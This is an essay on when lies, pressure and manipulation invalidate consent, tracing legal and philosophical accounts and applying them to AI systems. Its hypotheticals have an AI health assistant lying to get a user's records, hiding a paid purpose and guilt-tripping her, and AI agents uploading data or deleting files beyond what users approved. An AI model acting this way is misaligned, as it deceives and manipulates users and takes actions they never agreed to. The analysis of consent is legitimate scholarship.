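# When AI persuasion invalidates a user's consent

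## What consent does and how deception can undo it

Consent is agreement that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Entering a stranger's house is trespass unless the owner agrees to it. Cutting into a patient is battery, the legal term for harmful or offensive contact with another person's body, unless the patient agrees to the surgery. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd writes that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake", a line Sommers quotes in *Commonsense Consent* (2020).

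Lies and pressure can invalidate consent, and courts have been deciding which ones do for well over a century. The same problem now arises with AI assistants and chatbots, which hold long conversations with users and may then ask them to agree to something, such as making a purchase or sharing private data.

Philosophers usually explain consent in terms of rights. People have rights over their bodies and property, which give everyone else a duty not to interfere. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* describes "permissive consent" as the waiver of such a right, which releases someone from that duty. The release is limited, as in an example from *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018) in which a woman asks a friend to pierce her ears. She permits only that friend to do it, and only to her ears, and she expects a clean needle without having to say so.

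American tort law, which covers the injuries for which one person can sue another, takes much the same view of consent. The ALI Adviser's *Restatement of the Law, Torts* excerpts a draft circulated in 2019 by the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law called restatements. (The finished volume came out in April 2026, according to the American Law Institute's *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available*.) The draft describes consent as a power to let someone else cross the boundary of one's private domain. Under the draft, a contact is not wrongful if the person consented to it, even if it hurts her, so whether it was wrongful can depend on whether her consent was valid.

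### When a yes counts

A person who says or thinks yes gives factual consent, a term Sommers takes from the theorist Peter Westen. Valid consent is consent that actually gives permission. Confusingly, both ordinary speakers and courts use the word "consent" for both. For example, under the California jury instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 1303. Invalid Consent* (2003), jurors who conclude that a defendant got the plaintiff's consent by fraud must find that the plaintiff "did not consent". The plaintiff did say yes, so this finding means that the consent was not valid.

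On the usual account, a person's consent is valid only if she knows what she is agreeing to, is free to refuse, and is competent to decide. Fraud undermines her knowledge of what she is agreeing to, and coercion makes her less free to refuse. Competence can fail without anyone causing it. For example, if a patient seems confused after a blow to the head, his physician has to check that he can decide for himself before acting on his agreement to a risky treatment.

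The knowledge condition is hard to specify, because nobody knows everything about what she agrees to and plenty of ignorance is harmless. Dougherty sorts theories of how much ignorance invalidates consent into two families. "Awareness-first" theories start with what a person must be aware of to consent. "Duty-first" theories start with the duties the asker owes her, such as not lying, and count her consent invalid when the asker breaks one.

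The two families differ on cases where someone is ignorant but nobody lied. Suppose Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. In earlier work, Dougherty argued that people consent only to what they intend to allow, and he accepted that Courtney's consent therefore fails, even though Candace is blameless. Bromwich and Millum think this can't be right. They point out that after two near strangers have a successful first date, there is very probably some fact about one of them that would put the other off. If any such fact made sex between them non-consensual, they would first have to spend at least an hour going through possible deal breakers. Bromwich and Millum also object that the view cannot distinguish invalid consent from consent that a person merely comes to regret.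 They propose separating what the person asking for consent must disclose from what the person giving it must understand. On their account, the fault of a lie lies in the disclosure, through which the liar takes control of the decision.

The objection is a good one, but duty-first theories also have a problem. Few people think that every small lie invalidates every agreement, so defenders of these theories must specify which duties of honesty matter for consent.

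### Lies about the act and lies about the reasons

Lawyers' old answer is to sort lies by their subject. Fraud in the factum is deception about what a person is agreeing to, so that she agrees to one thing and the deceiver does another. The stock example appears in the official comment to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for American business law. A man signs a promissory note, a written promise to pay money, because someone has convinced him that it is a receipt. His signature has no effect, since he never intended to sign a note. He can use this defence only if he had no reasonable opportunity to find out what the paper was. Courts consider factors such as his education, his ability to read English and whether he had good reason to trust the person who handed it to him.

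In fraud in the inducement, a person gets what they agreed to but was deceived about a reason for agreeing. For example, a seller winds a used car's odometer back from 60,000 miles to 18,000, and a buyer takes the car. She gets the car she looked at and meant to buy, but she was deceived about its mileage, which was one of her reasons for wanting it. The example comes from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, which Open Casebook's *Defenses* reprints in part.

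The distinction requires a way to tell what is essential to an act from the circumstances around it, and critics doubt that there is one. The buyer's agreement could be described as an agreement to buy "this car" or "this car with 18,000 miles on it". On the second description, she never got what she agreed to, and the odometer trick becomes fraud in the factum. Dougherty reports the same complaint about sexual consent, the subject of most of the philosophical argument. If the act is "sex with a single man", then a husband who hides his marriage has lied about the act itself. In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) try to preserve part of the distinction. They argue that in the cases that interest them, the victim's consent is valid but applies to a different act from the one that happened, and that the conventions of language help settle which act she agreed to.

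Sommers collects many American cases in which deception did not invalidate consent, although judges like to say that fraud destroys all consent. In most states, sex obtained by deception is not rape, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether police may lie to get permission for a search. Two old New York cases with similar facts had opposite outcomes. In 1888 a court held John De Leon guilty of kidnapping because he had lured a young woman onto a steamship to Panama by promising her a job as a governess, when he meant to put her to work in a brothel. Two years later, in *People v. Fitzpatrick*, a young man boarded a ship to Mexico expecting railroad work at 35 American dollars a month, but the job really paid one Mexican dollar. This was "a shabby trick, but not a crime", so it was not kidnapping.

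Both victims boarded the ship they meant to board, and both lies were about the job at the other end. The best defence of treating the two cases differently is probably that De Leon lied about the kind of work, while the railroad recruiter lied only about the pay. But that defence has to count the kind of work waiting in Panama as part of the act of boarding a ship, which is a strained description of the act.

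### Whether the lie mattered, and what becomes of the agreement

Under section 162 of the Restatement, a false statement is material if it would be likely to sway a reasonable person, or if the speaker knows that it is likely to sway this particular listener. In the illustrations in Open Casebook, a seller who honestly misstates a racehorse's time over a mile has made a material misstatement, since any buyer would care. Honestly naming the wrong stable as the horse's birthplace is not material, even if the buyer signs because their grandfather founded that stable. The same mistake becomes material if the seller knows about the grandfather.

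Materiality and essentiality are easy to confuse. An odometer reading is material to almost any buyer, but on the traditional view it is not essential to the sale.

Those racehorse sellers were all honest. The Restatement's rule for deliberate lies is harsher, and the victim can cancel the contract even if the lie was immaterial. She still has to show that the lie contributed substantially to her decision and that she was justified in relying on it, which she may not have been if it concerned something peripheral. The corresponding tort rule, which applies when people sue for fraud, does require the lie to be material.

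Void and voidable describe what happens to the agreement. A void agreement never took effect. For example, there is no contract if someone grips another person's hand and forces it to write a signature. A voidable agreement stands until the wronged party cancels it, so the car buyer who discovers the true mileage can undo the sale or keep the car. Dougherty writes that fraudulent inducements typically leave a property exchange "legally void", but the Restatement's term would be voidable. A note signed at gunpoint is void according to the commercial code's official comment, while the Restatement reserves that result for actual physical force and treats agreement under threat as voidable.

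### Persuasion with and without lies

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them, fair or unfair. Most of it is harmless.

Deception is causing a false belief, whether by a false statement or by a true one that misleads. For example, a seller misleads a buyer with a true statement if he says that a court has upheld his title to some land but doesn't mention the appeal. Dougherty counts only intentional cases as deception. Contract law uses the broader term "misrepresentation", which also covers unintentional cases, such as a typist's error that lists a 1200-kilowatt generator as a 2100-kilowatt one. Keeping a secret, such as not giving out one's address, isn't deception as long as the silence creates no false belief.

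Coercion is getting agreement by force or threat. In contract law the threat must be improper and must leave the victim no reasonable alternative.

A working definition of manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, though some philosophers define it in terms of trickery or pressure instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) includes guilt trips and nagging among its examples. Nagging is a problem for any theory that defines manipulation as hidden influence, because the target nearly always notices it. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines valid consent, though they agree much less about which influences are manipulative.

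The law's nearest equivalent is undue influence, which lets a person cancel an agreement that someone obtained through unfair pressure in a relationship of trust or dominance, even if no one lied. For example, in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, a 1966 California case, police had arrested a schoolteacher, Donald Odorizzi, on charges that a court later dismissed. By his account, he had gone forty hours without sleep when the superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. He signed a resignation after they told him that they had his interests at heart, that there was no time to see a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicize the affair unless he resigned at once.

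The appeals court found that he had not made out a case of duress or fraud, but it let him sue for undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". The judges listed the usual signs of such persuasion, including an odd hour or place, a demand to finish the business immediately, several persuaders working on one person, and no outside adviser. They added that a woman who buys a dress on impulse cannot undo the sale just because the saleswoman used all her wiles.

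### Three separate questions

When a persuader gets someone's consent by doubtful means, we can ask whether the persuader acted wrongly, whether the consent is invalid, and what remedy follows. These are separate questions, though people tend to treat them as one.

Dougherty insists that wrongdoing and failed consent can each occur without the other. The railroad recruiter's trick was shabby, but the court refused to treat his victim as kidnapped. The seller who misremembers his horse's speed has done nothing dishonest, but the buyer can still cancel the sale. Most people would also excuse some deceptions altogether. For example, two people haggling over a car lease may each hide how far they would go on price, and their agreement is still valid.

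The remedy can also depend on facts unrelated to the dealings between the deceiver and the deceived. Suppose a buyer pays for goods with a promissory note, and the seller, who never meant to deliver, sells the note to a third person who buys it in good faith. The buyer could have refused to pay the seller, but under the commercial code she generally has to pay the third person. By contrast, someone who signed a note thinking it was a receipt, and had no reasonable way of knowing better, owes the third person nothing. In commercial law, the distinction between these two kinds of fraud determines which of two innocent people bears the loss. It isn't obvious that a distinction made for that purpose should also determine whether a patient or a lover consented.

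Remedies vary in medicine too. A patient who did not give informed consent may have a claim for battery or negligence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. A person whose consent remains valid may still have a legal claim. For example, the buyer with the sentimental attachment to his grandfather's stable cannot cancel the purchase for misrepresentation if the seller's mistake was innocent, but he may have a claim for breach of warranty.

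### Ana's medical records

An AI health assistant asks a user, Ana, to agree to send her medical records to a partner clinic. In each of five versions of this case, Ana says yes and the clinic receives the records.

1. Wrong act. Ana reads in the chat that her yes will save a private copy of her records. The assistant sends them to the clinic.
2. Important lie. The records go where Ana expects them to go. The assistant's message was that her doctor had asked for them, and her doctor had not.
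3. Trivial lie. The records go where Ana expects, and the one false statement in the conversation is the year in which the clinic opened.
4. Hidden purpose. Every statement in the conversation is true. The assistant is under instructions to win Ana's agreement for a fee, and nothing in the conversation mentions this.
5. Pressure. Every statement is true and the assistant discloses everything, the instructions and the fee included. It also asks again each time Ana declines, with messages that play on her guilt, until she agrees.

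## Sham treatment and impersonation: lies about the act itself

The distinction between lies about the act and lies about the reasons for agreeing has been tested hardest in the criminal law of sexual consent. If judges misapply it to a promissory note, the wrong person loses money, but in a rape trial it can decide whether a defendant is guilty of one of the gravest crimes or, sometimes, of no crime at all.

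### Sham treatment

The older English cases concern sham treatment. In *R v Flattery* (1877), judges upheld the rape conviction of a man who had persuaded a nineteen-year-old that intercourse was a surgical operation. In *R v Williams* (1923), the defendant was also guilty of rape, having persuaded a sixteen-year-old that intercourse was a procedure to improve her singing voice. Neither victim knew that the act was sex. In *R. v. Hutchinson* (2014), judges of the Supreme Court of Canada reasoned that the young woman in *Flattery* had consented to an operation and to nothing sexual, so there was no consent to sex for the fraud to invalidate.

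In *Boro v. Superior Court* (1985), a California Court of Appeal case, the victim knew she was agreeing to sex. Ms. R., a hotel clerk, got a phone call from a man who said he was a hospital doctor and that a blood test had shown she had a dangerous and perhaps fatal disease. He offered her two treatments. One was painful surgery, with six weeks in hospital, for $9,000. The other was sex with an anonymous donor who carried a curative serum, for $4,500, with $1,000 accepted as a down payment. The caller, Daniel Boro, then came to her hotel room as the donor. She testified that she agreed only because she thought her life was in danger.

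Prosecutors charged Boro under a statute that made it rape to have sex with someone "unconscious of the nature of the act". They argued that Ms. R. fitted that description because she believed the intercourse was a medical treatment. Two of the three judges disagreed and ordered the charge dismissed. In their view, she understood what the act was, and Boro had lied about why she should agree to it. They contrasted her with the patients in a 1962 case, *People v. Minkowski*, who had agreed to treatment with a medical instrument and did not know that the doctor was having sex with them. The majority also worried that a broader rule would reach too far, and asked in a footnote whether it would make a rapist of a man who seduces someone with promises of travel or fame.

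Justice Holmdahl dissented, relying on a newer statute that required a consenting person to act freely and to know "the nature of the act or transaction involved". He took the word "transaction" to cover more than the physical act and concluded that the legislature wanted to limit consent to agreement obtained "without substantial fraud or deceit".

The majority's distinction is understandable, since Ms. R. knew that she was agreeing to sex and the victims in *Flattery* and *Williams* did not. But she didn't want sex with a stranger any more than they did. Boro's lie also worked much like a threat, because it convinced her that she would die if she refused. The trial court had already dismissed a separate charge based on force or fear of immediate injury. Charges of attempted theft and burglary remained. Modern English law might well treat her case differently. Under the Sexual Offences Act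 2003, there is no consent if the defendant deliberately deceived the victim about the "nature or purpose" of the act, and Ms. R. thought its purpose was to cure her.

### Impersonation

A man might get into a woman's bed in the dark and have sex with her by pretending to be her husband. The California Court of Appeal quoted a criminal law textbook by Perkins and Boyce on how courts had split over whether this is rape. Some held that the woman consents to exactly what happens, sexual intercourse, so the lie is fraud in the inducement and there is no rape. Others held that she consents to sex within her marriage but what happens is adultery, so the lie is fraud in the factum and the act is rape. According to the textbook, these courts agreed on the principle and disagreed only about how to apply it.

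In *R v Dee* (1884), an Irish court held that having sex with a woman by impersonating her husband was rape. One judge reasoned that the person who was to perform the act "was part of its essence". Legislatures later settled the matter by statute, but some left gaps. California's law mentioned only husbands and wives. The ABA Journal's *California Appeals Court Rules Sex by Impersonation Is Not Rape* describes the case of Julio Morales, who entered a sleeping woman's dark bedroom after her boyfriend left. She said that she fought him off once she realized who he was. The appeals court ruled that trickery could not support a rape conviction because she was unmarried, though prosecutors could retry him on the theory that she had been asleep. California's legislature has since closed that gap and criminalized some medical pretences like Boro's.

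Most people feel that the husband's impersonator does something far worse than a man who lies about his job, and Sommers has since tested ordinary judgments about an impersonation story. The English statute, however, covers only someone who impersonates "a person known personally to the complainant". A chatbot that claims to be human is a different kind of impostor, because it needn't pose as anyone the user knows. English law also treats a bigamist's second spouse as having consented, despite the deception. In 2018 English judges upheld a decision not to prosecute an undercover police officer who had a relationship with an environmental activist while infiltrating her group, although she would have refused him if she had known he was a police officer.

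### An unpaid fee and a false vasectomy

For a long time, English judges treated impersonation and sham treatment as the only lies that could invalidate sexual consent. In *R v Linekar* (1994), a man promised a sex worker £25 that he never intended to pay. The jury convicted him of rape, and its foreman explained that the fraud about payment had invalidated her consent. The appeal judges quashed the conviction because the lie concerned neither his identity nor the nature of the act, even though the fee was presumably the whole reason she agreed.

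Later judges held that consent could also fail if someone lied about their gender, if a man secretly went without the condom his partner had insisted on, or if he promised to withdraw but never meant to. In *R v Lawrance* (2020), the English Court of Appeal considered a lie that looked very similar. Jason Lawrance had repeatedly assured a woman that he had had a vasectomy. She had made it clear that she did not want to risk pregnancy, and she agreed to sex without a condom because of his assurances. The next morning he wrote to her that he was still fertile. She became pregnant and had an abortion.

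A jury convicted Lawrance of rape on these facts, but the Court of Appeal quashed those convictions, while his convictions for offences against other women stood. The judges asked whether the lie was "closely connected" to the nature or purpose of intercourse rather than to the broad circumstances around it. They reasoned that the woman had set no physical limits and had agreed to unprotected intercourse, which is what took place. In their view, Lawrance had deceived her about the risks and consequences.

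The trial judge had thought this distinction "artificial", because a condom, withdrawal and a vasectomy are all ways to prevent pregnancy. Krebs (2020) makes much the same criticism in *Rape, consent and a lie about fertility*. She argues that the result can depend on whether a method of contraception keeps out ejaculate or only sperm, and that such a subtle distinction is difficult to justify.

The appeal judges said that a lie does not invalidate consent merely because the woman would have refused if she had known the truth. They reasoned that people would also refuse sex if they knew the truth about a partner's marriage, politics or wealth, and they did not believe Parliament had meant to make all such liars rapists. That is a good argument against treating every decisive lie as invalidating consent, but it doesn't show that a lie about a vasectomy should be treated like a lie about a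 salary.

### Condoms in the Supreme Court of Canada

Canadian courts first decide whether the complainant voluntarily agreed to "the sexual activity in question." If she did, they decide whether something, such as fraud, cancelled her agreement. To establish fraud, the prosecution must prove both a lie and a significant risk of serious bodily harm, or something equally grave.

In *Hutchinson*, a woman had insisted on a condom to avoid pregnancy, and her partner secretly poked holes in it. All seven judges upheld his conviction for sexual assault, but they split four to three on the reason. The majority defined the sexual activity as the basic physical act, its sexual nature and the identity of the partner. The woman had agreed to the activity because she had agreed to intercourse with this man, and the state of the condom was a condition or quality of the act. The majority held that fraud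 invalidated her consent, because he had lied and exposed her to a pregnancy she had chosen to avoid.

The other three judges thought that people consent to how someone touches them as well as to whether he does. Someone who agrees to sex with a condom means an intact one, so the woman had not agreed to what happened. They would not have counted a partner's age, wealth, marital status or health as part of the sexual activity.

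The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada replied with cases that are awkward for the minority's test. A man who swaps his partner's contraceptive pills for sugar pills does something just as bad as a man who pierces a condom, but he does not change how he touches her. A woman who lies about using a diaphragm might be guilty under the test, while a woman who lies about taking the pill would not be. The majority also called the American distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement "unworkable". But they kept a small version of it, since their definition of the activity still included the sexual nature of the act and the partner's identity.

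Eight years later, in *R. v. Kirkpatrick* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a case in which the man wore no condom. The complainant had told Ross Kirkpatrick that she only had sex with condoms. He used one the first time they had sex that night but not the second, and she found out only afterwards. The trial judge applied *Hutchinson* and found that she had consented to all the physical acts. He also found no evidence of fraud, because Kirkpatrick had not tried to convince her that he was wearing a condom, and he dismissed the charge.

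All nine judges of the Supreme Court agreed that there should be a new trial. Five of them held that condom use is part of the sexual activity when a person has made it a condition of her consent. They reasoned that sex without a condom is physically different because it involves direct contact with skin, just as permission to touch a woman's chest over her clothes is not permission to reach underneath. The majority also thought that fraud was the wrong test, because it would force prosecutors to prove a deception even where a man had simply ignored a refusal, and its requirement of serious harm would leave some people without protection.

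The majority left *Hutchinson* in place for sabotaged condoms. The other four judges thought this made no sense. They read *Hutchinson* as having excluded condoms from the sexual activity altogether, and they would have sent the case back for a trial about fraud. Their complaint is hard to answer, because Canadian law now treats sex without an agreed condom as a different act but treats a condom with a hole in it only as a question of fraud.

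### The same night described twice

In the lower appeal court, Justice Groberman agreed with the trial judge that there was no evidence that Kirkpatrick had tried to deceive the complainant about the condom. He therefore thought that fraud was not at issue and that only her agreement mattered.

If the complainant agreed to "intercourse", her consent covered what happened. Only fraud could then cancel that consent, and there was no fraud, so Kirkpatrick's acquittal would stand.

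Suppose she agreed to "intercourse with a condom". That is not what happened, so her consent did not cover what he did. The prosecution doesn't have to prove a lie or a serious risk of harm, and the acquittal is overturned.

The evidence is the same in both versions. Groberman adopted the longer description and voted for a new trial. The act can also be described in two ways in *Boro*, where the prosecutors called it "medical treatment" and the majority called it "intercourse", and in *Lawrance*, where it could be called "unprotected sex" or "sex with an infertile man". Peter Westen, whom the *Hutchinson* majority quotes, concludes that judges can label any fraud they consider serious enough as fraud in the factum. If so, the label follows from their verdict and cannot be the reason for it.

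The best defence of the distinction is to describe the act only by its physical facts, as the *Kirkpatrick* majority tried to do. A lie about wearing a condom then concerns the act, while a lie about salary does not. But this defence can't explain impersonation. In an Ontario case from 2010, a woman believed that she was with her boyfriend when she was with his identical twin. The judges held that she had not consented to the sexual activity, and the *Hutchinson* majority approved that decision. Presumably there was little or no physical difference between what she agreed to and what happened. The twin's lie seems to concern the act because of a judgment about importance, namely that it matters enormously who one's partner is.

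Another defence is to let each person define the act she consents to. If she says "only with a condom", the condom is part of the act. This respects her choices, but she could also say "only with a bachelor" or "only with someone who voted as I did". If these conditions count too, any lie without which she would have refused becomes a lie about the act, and the distinction between lies about the act and other lies mostly disappears.

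### Rubenfeld's riddle

It may be a mistake to distinguish lies about the act itself from other lies. *The Riddle of Rape-by-Deception and the Myth of Sexual Autonomy* (Rubenfeld, 2013) starts with how American law treats deception outside rape cases. A man who enters a house by pretending to read the meter commits trespass, and a man who poses as a doctor in order to touch a woman commits battery. Courts have often held that consent obtained by deception is no consent. If rape is sex without consent, then sex obtained by deception should be rape.

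Hardly any American court accepts this, and most people don't either. In 2010 a Jerusalem court convicted a man named Kashour of rape for posing as a Jewish bachelor who wanted a serious relationship, and many Americans recoiled at the ruling. Kashour denied having said that he was Jewish, and the woman had at first alleged forcible rape, so the facts remain disputed. American courts usually answer that rape requires force and that a lie isn't force. But most scholars of rape law want to weaken or abolish the force requirement, because it excludes many people who were pressured or intimidated into sex without violence. Rubenfeld argues that without this requirement, nothing would stop the law from treating sex obtained by deception as rape.

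He solves this by denying that rape law protects sexual autonomy, which he defines as a right to decide with whom and in what circumstances to have sex. He compares rape to slavery and torture, which violate what he calls a person's right to "self-possession". This account explains why most lies do not amount to rape. He admits that it also makes the force requirement look more defensible than its critics think.

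The riddle assumes that rape law is the lone exception to the rule that deception invalidates consent, which is too strong. Rubenfeld cites the De Leon kidnapping case, but the court in *Fitzpatrick* reached the opposite result on similar facts. The sale of the car with the false odometer reading is only voidable. Even battery doesn't follow the rule, since the *Hutchinson* majority notes that American courts apply the distinction between factum and inducement to battery as well as to rape. Rape law may still be unusually tolerant of lies.

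Rubenfeld's solution has its own problem. His theory centres on force, but the defendant in *Flattery* used a lie instead, and few people want to reverse his conviction. The theory has trouble explaining why that conviction was right.

### Dougherty on deal breakers

Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, accepts Rubenfeld's premises and follows them to the conclusion Rubenfeld resists, but only as a claim about morality. He leaves open what the criminal law should do and whether "rape" is the right word. He argues against the "Lenient Thesis", the common opinion that it is only a minor wrong to get someone into bed by lying about things like one's natural hair colour, occupation or romantic intentions.

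He argues that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong because sex without valid consent is seriously wrong, and someone who is deceived into sex hasn't given valid consent. He limits this claim to deception that concerns the sexual encounter and hides a deal breaker, meaning a feature that would have made the other person unwilling, all things considered. If a man starts a conversation by pretending to admire a stranger's umbrella, his lie doesn't invalidate her later consent to sex, as long as learning the truth wouldn't change her mind.

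A deal breaker is a stricter version of what lawyers call a material fact, because the hidden fact must be decisive for the particular person deceived. In Dougherty's example, you offer to dye my hair chestnut brown, I agree, and you use pink dye. I permitted only the brown dye, so you had no valid consent for what you did.

The example is persuasive but easy, because pink dye is a different substance and a judge who believed firmly in fraud in the factum would reach the same verdict. To extend the argument to a lie about one's job, Dougherty says that each person is an essential part of the sexual encounter, so deception about the person is deception about the encounter. This argument again relies on the longer description. A critic who thinks that a man's profession is a circumstance surrounding sex will not accept it.

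Dougherty's best reply is that people are entitled to refuse sex for any reason, including reasons others find shallow, and that popular opinion about sexual ethics has been wrong before. That seems right, but a right to refuse for any reason does not by itself show that every lie that prevents a refusal is equally serious. Alan Wertheimer, who shares some of Dougherty's doubts about lenient attitudes, thinks the seriousness of non-consensual sex depends on the harm the victim could expect.

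### Bromwich and Millum on control

Bromwich and Millum agree with Dougherty that a lie about a deal breaker invalidates consent, but they reject his explanation of why. One of their objections is that his view would let people validate consent after the fact. Suppose Riya would never knowingly sleep with a married man, but she sleeps with Owen after he falsely tells her he is single. Later she finds out he is married and discovers that she doesn't mind. On Dougherty's view, they argue, her invalid consent would become valid.

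They locate the problem in what Owen did with his knowledge. If a person asking for consent lies about a fact that would settle the other's decision, and has reason to think it would, he controls the decision as well as the information. They compare this with coercion. Yadira could get fifty dollars from Dashawn by threatening to post intimate pictures of him, or by telling him she is collecting for child refugees and then keeping the money. Either way, she bends his decision to her own purposes by means she has no right to use, so his agreement isn't voluntary.

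This account handles the antique skis example better than Dougherty's did. Candace knew no more about Stalin than Courtney did, so she had no hidden fact she could use to control Courtney. The account also covers some omissions. A doctor who lists a drug's side effects and leaves out a serious one hasn't lied, but the patient will assume the list is complete.

The comparison with coercion causes trouble, though, because threats come in degrees. If Yadira had only threatened to stroke Dashawn's hair, his agreement would still have been voluntary. Neil Manson argues that lies come in degrees too, so that only deception about a strong deal breaker invalidates consent. He measures strength by how different things would have to be for the person not to mind. Bromwich and Millum answer that a deceived woman did in fact mind, and it is no comfort to her that she might easily not have. That is a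 fair objection to Manson's measure, but it doesn't rule out others, such as how much the hidden fact mattered to her. If a weak threat leaves consent intact even when it succeeds, we still need to know why a lie that barely tips a decision always invalidates it.

Their account also depends on which attempts at control are illegitimate. The people haggling over the car lease may each hide a fact that would determine the other's decision, but their agreement is still valid.

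Consent can also fail in a way that control cannot explain. Suppose a patient agrees to surgery on her left knee, but the surgeon operates on the right one because of an honest mix-up in the paperwork. Nobody controlled her decision, but nobody had her permission to cut into that knee. So we seem to need to ask both whether the consent covers what happened and whether someone obtained it by illegitimate means. The old idea of fraud in the factum helps answer the first question, even if it is a poor way to answer the second.

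### Ana's records and an agent's approval prompt

In the first version of the records example, Ana reads that saying yes will save a private copy of her medical records, but the assistant sends them to a clinic. This is fraud in the factum on any natural description. Ana is like the man who signs a promissory note thinking it is a receipt. The chat included no request as broad as "let the assistant handle her records", so it would be unnatural to describe her as having agreed to that.

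Suppose Ana would gladly have sent her records to the clinic if the assistant had asked. Then there is no deal breaker, and it is hard to say that the false message controlled her decision about the transfer, because she never made one. Her yes still doesn't cover the transfer, because being willing to agree to something is not the same as agreeing to it. Here the old test gives a clearer answer than its rivals.

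The *Hutchinson* majority held that a mistake about the sexual nature of the act or the partner's identity defeats consent whether or not deception caused it. By the same reasoning, it makes no difference to Ana's consent whether the assistant misdescribed the transfer on purpose or because of a software fault, though it may matter a great deal for deciding whom to blame. This reasoning can therefore be applied to AI systems without settling the disputed question of whether they have intentions.

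AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, often ask for approval before they take a risky step. Suppose an agent asks, "Copy this folder to your backup drive?" The user clicks "approve", but the agent uploads the folder to a public website. The user approved only a backup, so the approval does not cover the upload.

A vaguer prompt again makes it unclear which description of the act the user approved. Suppose the agent asks, "Run the cleanup script?", and the script deletes temporary files along with three years of old drafts. The agent did what the user approved if she approved "running the script", but not if she approved "removing files that nobody needs". The judges in *Kirkpatrick* had to reconstruct an agreement from testimony, but here we can usually read the prompt. Since the agent or its developer chose the words, it seems fair to hold them to what an ordinary user would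 take those words to mean. A developer who writes "cleanup" on the button shouldn't be able to defend deleting the drafts on the grounds that the user agreed to run the script.

Some approval prompts show the exact command underneath a plain-language summary. If the summary is wrong, the rule about promissory notes suggests that the user's consent to the command depends on whether she had a reasonable opportunity to find out what she was approving. A programmer who could have read the command in two seconds has a weaker complaint than a user who can't understand it. Most people can understand only the summary, and they rely on the agent because they can't check its work.

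None of this helps a user when the prompt accurately describes the action but the agent lies about something else. Suppose an agent asks to email a signed contract to a supplier and falsely adds that the user's manager has approved the terms. The user clicks "approve", and the agent sends it. She agreed to exactly what the agent did, but she did so for a false reason.

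## Undercover reporters and a bridge-painting contract: lies about the reasons for agreeing

Undercover reporters also give an owner a false reason to let them in, then go only where he said they could. Several American courts have held that such reporters are not trespassers, though they would be if every decisive lie invalidated consent.

### Fake patients at an eye clinic

In 1993 a producer for the television network ABC was preparing a report on the Desnick Eye Center, a business with 25 offices that performed more than 10,000 cataract operations a year. Most of the patients were elderly, and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, paid for their surgery. The producer sent seven people with hidden cameras to offices in Wisconsin and Indiana, where they posed as patients and asked for eye examinations. Two were too young for Medicare, and the clinic's doctors told them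 they didn't need surgery. The doctors told four of the other five that they needed it. A professor of ophthalmology whom ABC had hired said on the programme that those four didn't need surgery.

The clinic and two of its surgeons sued ABC for trespass, among other things. In *J.H. Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies Incorporated*, Judge Posner (1995) accepted that the plaintiffs would not have let the testers in if they had known about the cameras. But he and his colleagues on the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the testers had not trespassed.

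Posner pointed out that people often get onto other people's property by deception. A restaurant critic hides his identity, a browser pretends to be interested in goods he can't afford, a false friend comes to dinner, and a car buyer invents a lower offer from another dealer. The owners might well have kept them out if they had known the truth, but hardly anyone would call them trespassers. Yet courts find trespass when a busybody gets into a house by pretending to read the meter, or when a competitor poses as a customer to steal trade secrets.

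Posner explained the difference by the interest that trespass law protects, which is the owner's interest in keeping his property free from intrusion. Fraud can't explain it because, as he wrote, "there is fraud in all the cases". A restaurant owner wants customers, and the critic is a customer. A homeowner doesn't want strangers in her house unless they have a job to do there, so the false meter reader is the kind of intruder trespass law is meant to keep out. The car dealer has a complaint about the invented offer, but he doesn't mind having the buyer in his showroom.

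The testers were more like the critic than the meter reader. They entered offices open to anyone who asked for an eye exam, and they recorded only their own conversations with the doctors. They didn't disrupt the clinic's work or reveal intimate details of anyone's life.

This reasoning explains sham treatment better than the *Boro* majority did. Ms. R. knew that she was agreeing to sex, but she wanted treatment for a deadly disease. Posner thinks that a man who gets sex by pretending to give medical treatment has certainly committed battery, whether or not his state calls it rape, because his victim has no desire to have sex with him. If a man instead seduces a woman with false promises of love, she does want to have sex with him, so on this view her consent stands.

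However, the result then depends on how we describe what the owner wants. The clinic wanted patients, and the testers were not really patients. Posner reached his result by describing them as people who asked for an eye examination. He acknowledged that the lines were not bright and "not even inevitable".

### A stranger at a birth

Posner contrasted the clinic with a much older case about a private home. On a stormy January night in Michigan, a doctor named De May went to attend Alvira Roberts, who was about to give birth. He was ill and tired, so he brought a young man named Scattergood, who knew nothing about medicine, to help carry his lantern and umbrella. The house measured fourteen feet by sixteen, so Scattergood could hear everything even when he sat facing the wall. At one point De May had him hold Mrs. Roberts's hand through a labour pain. She took him for a doctor or a medical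 student. When she learned the truth, she sued both men and won.

In *De May v. Roberts* (1881), Chief Justice Marston upheld the verdict. He wrote that Mrs. Roberts had a legal right to privacy at such a time. She had agreed to Scattergood's presence only because she supposed he was a physician, so her agreement did not prevent her from suing. The men were liable despite their evidence that they had behaved properly throughout.

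In Posner's retelling, the doctor presented his friend as a medical assistant. But according to Marston's opinion, De May truthfully told the husband that he had brought a friend to help carry his things, and the husband said "all right". The judges thought this was too vague to alert the couple, because the couple were entitled to assume that a doctor would not bring a layman to a birth. So the consent failed even though De May may not have lied. He let the couple go on believing what anyone in their position would have believed.

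### False résumés at a supermarket

In 1992 ABC sent two reporters, Lynne Dale and Susan Barnett, to investigate reports that the supermarket chain Food Lion was selling spoiled meat. They applied for jobs under false identities, with invented work histories and references. Barnett worked at a deli counter for two weeks and Dale wrapped meat for one week. They secretly recorded about 45 hours of film, some of it in the meat-cutting room and a manager's office.

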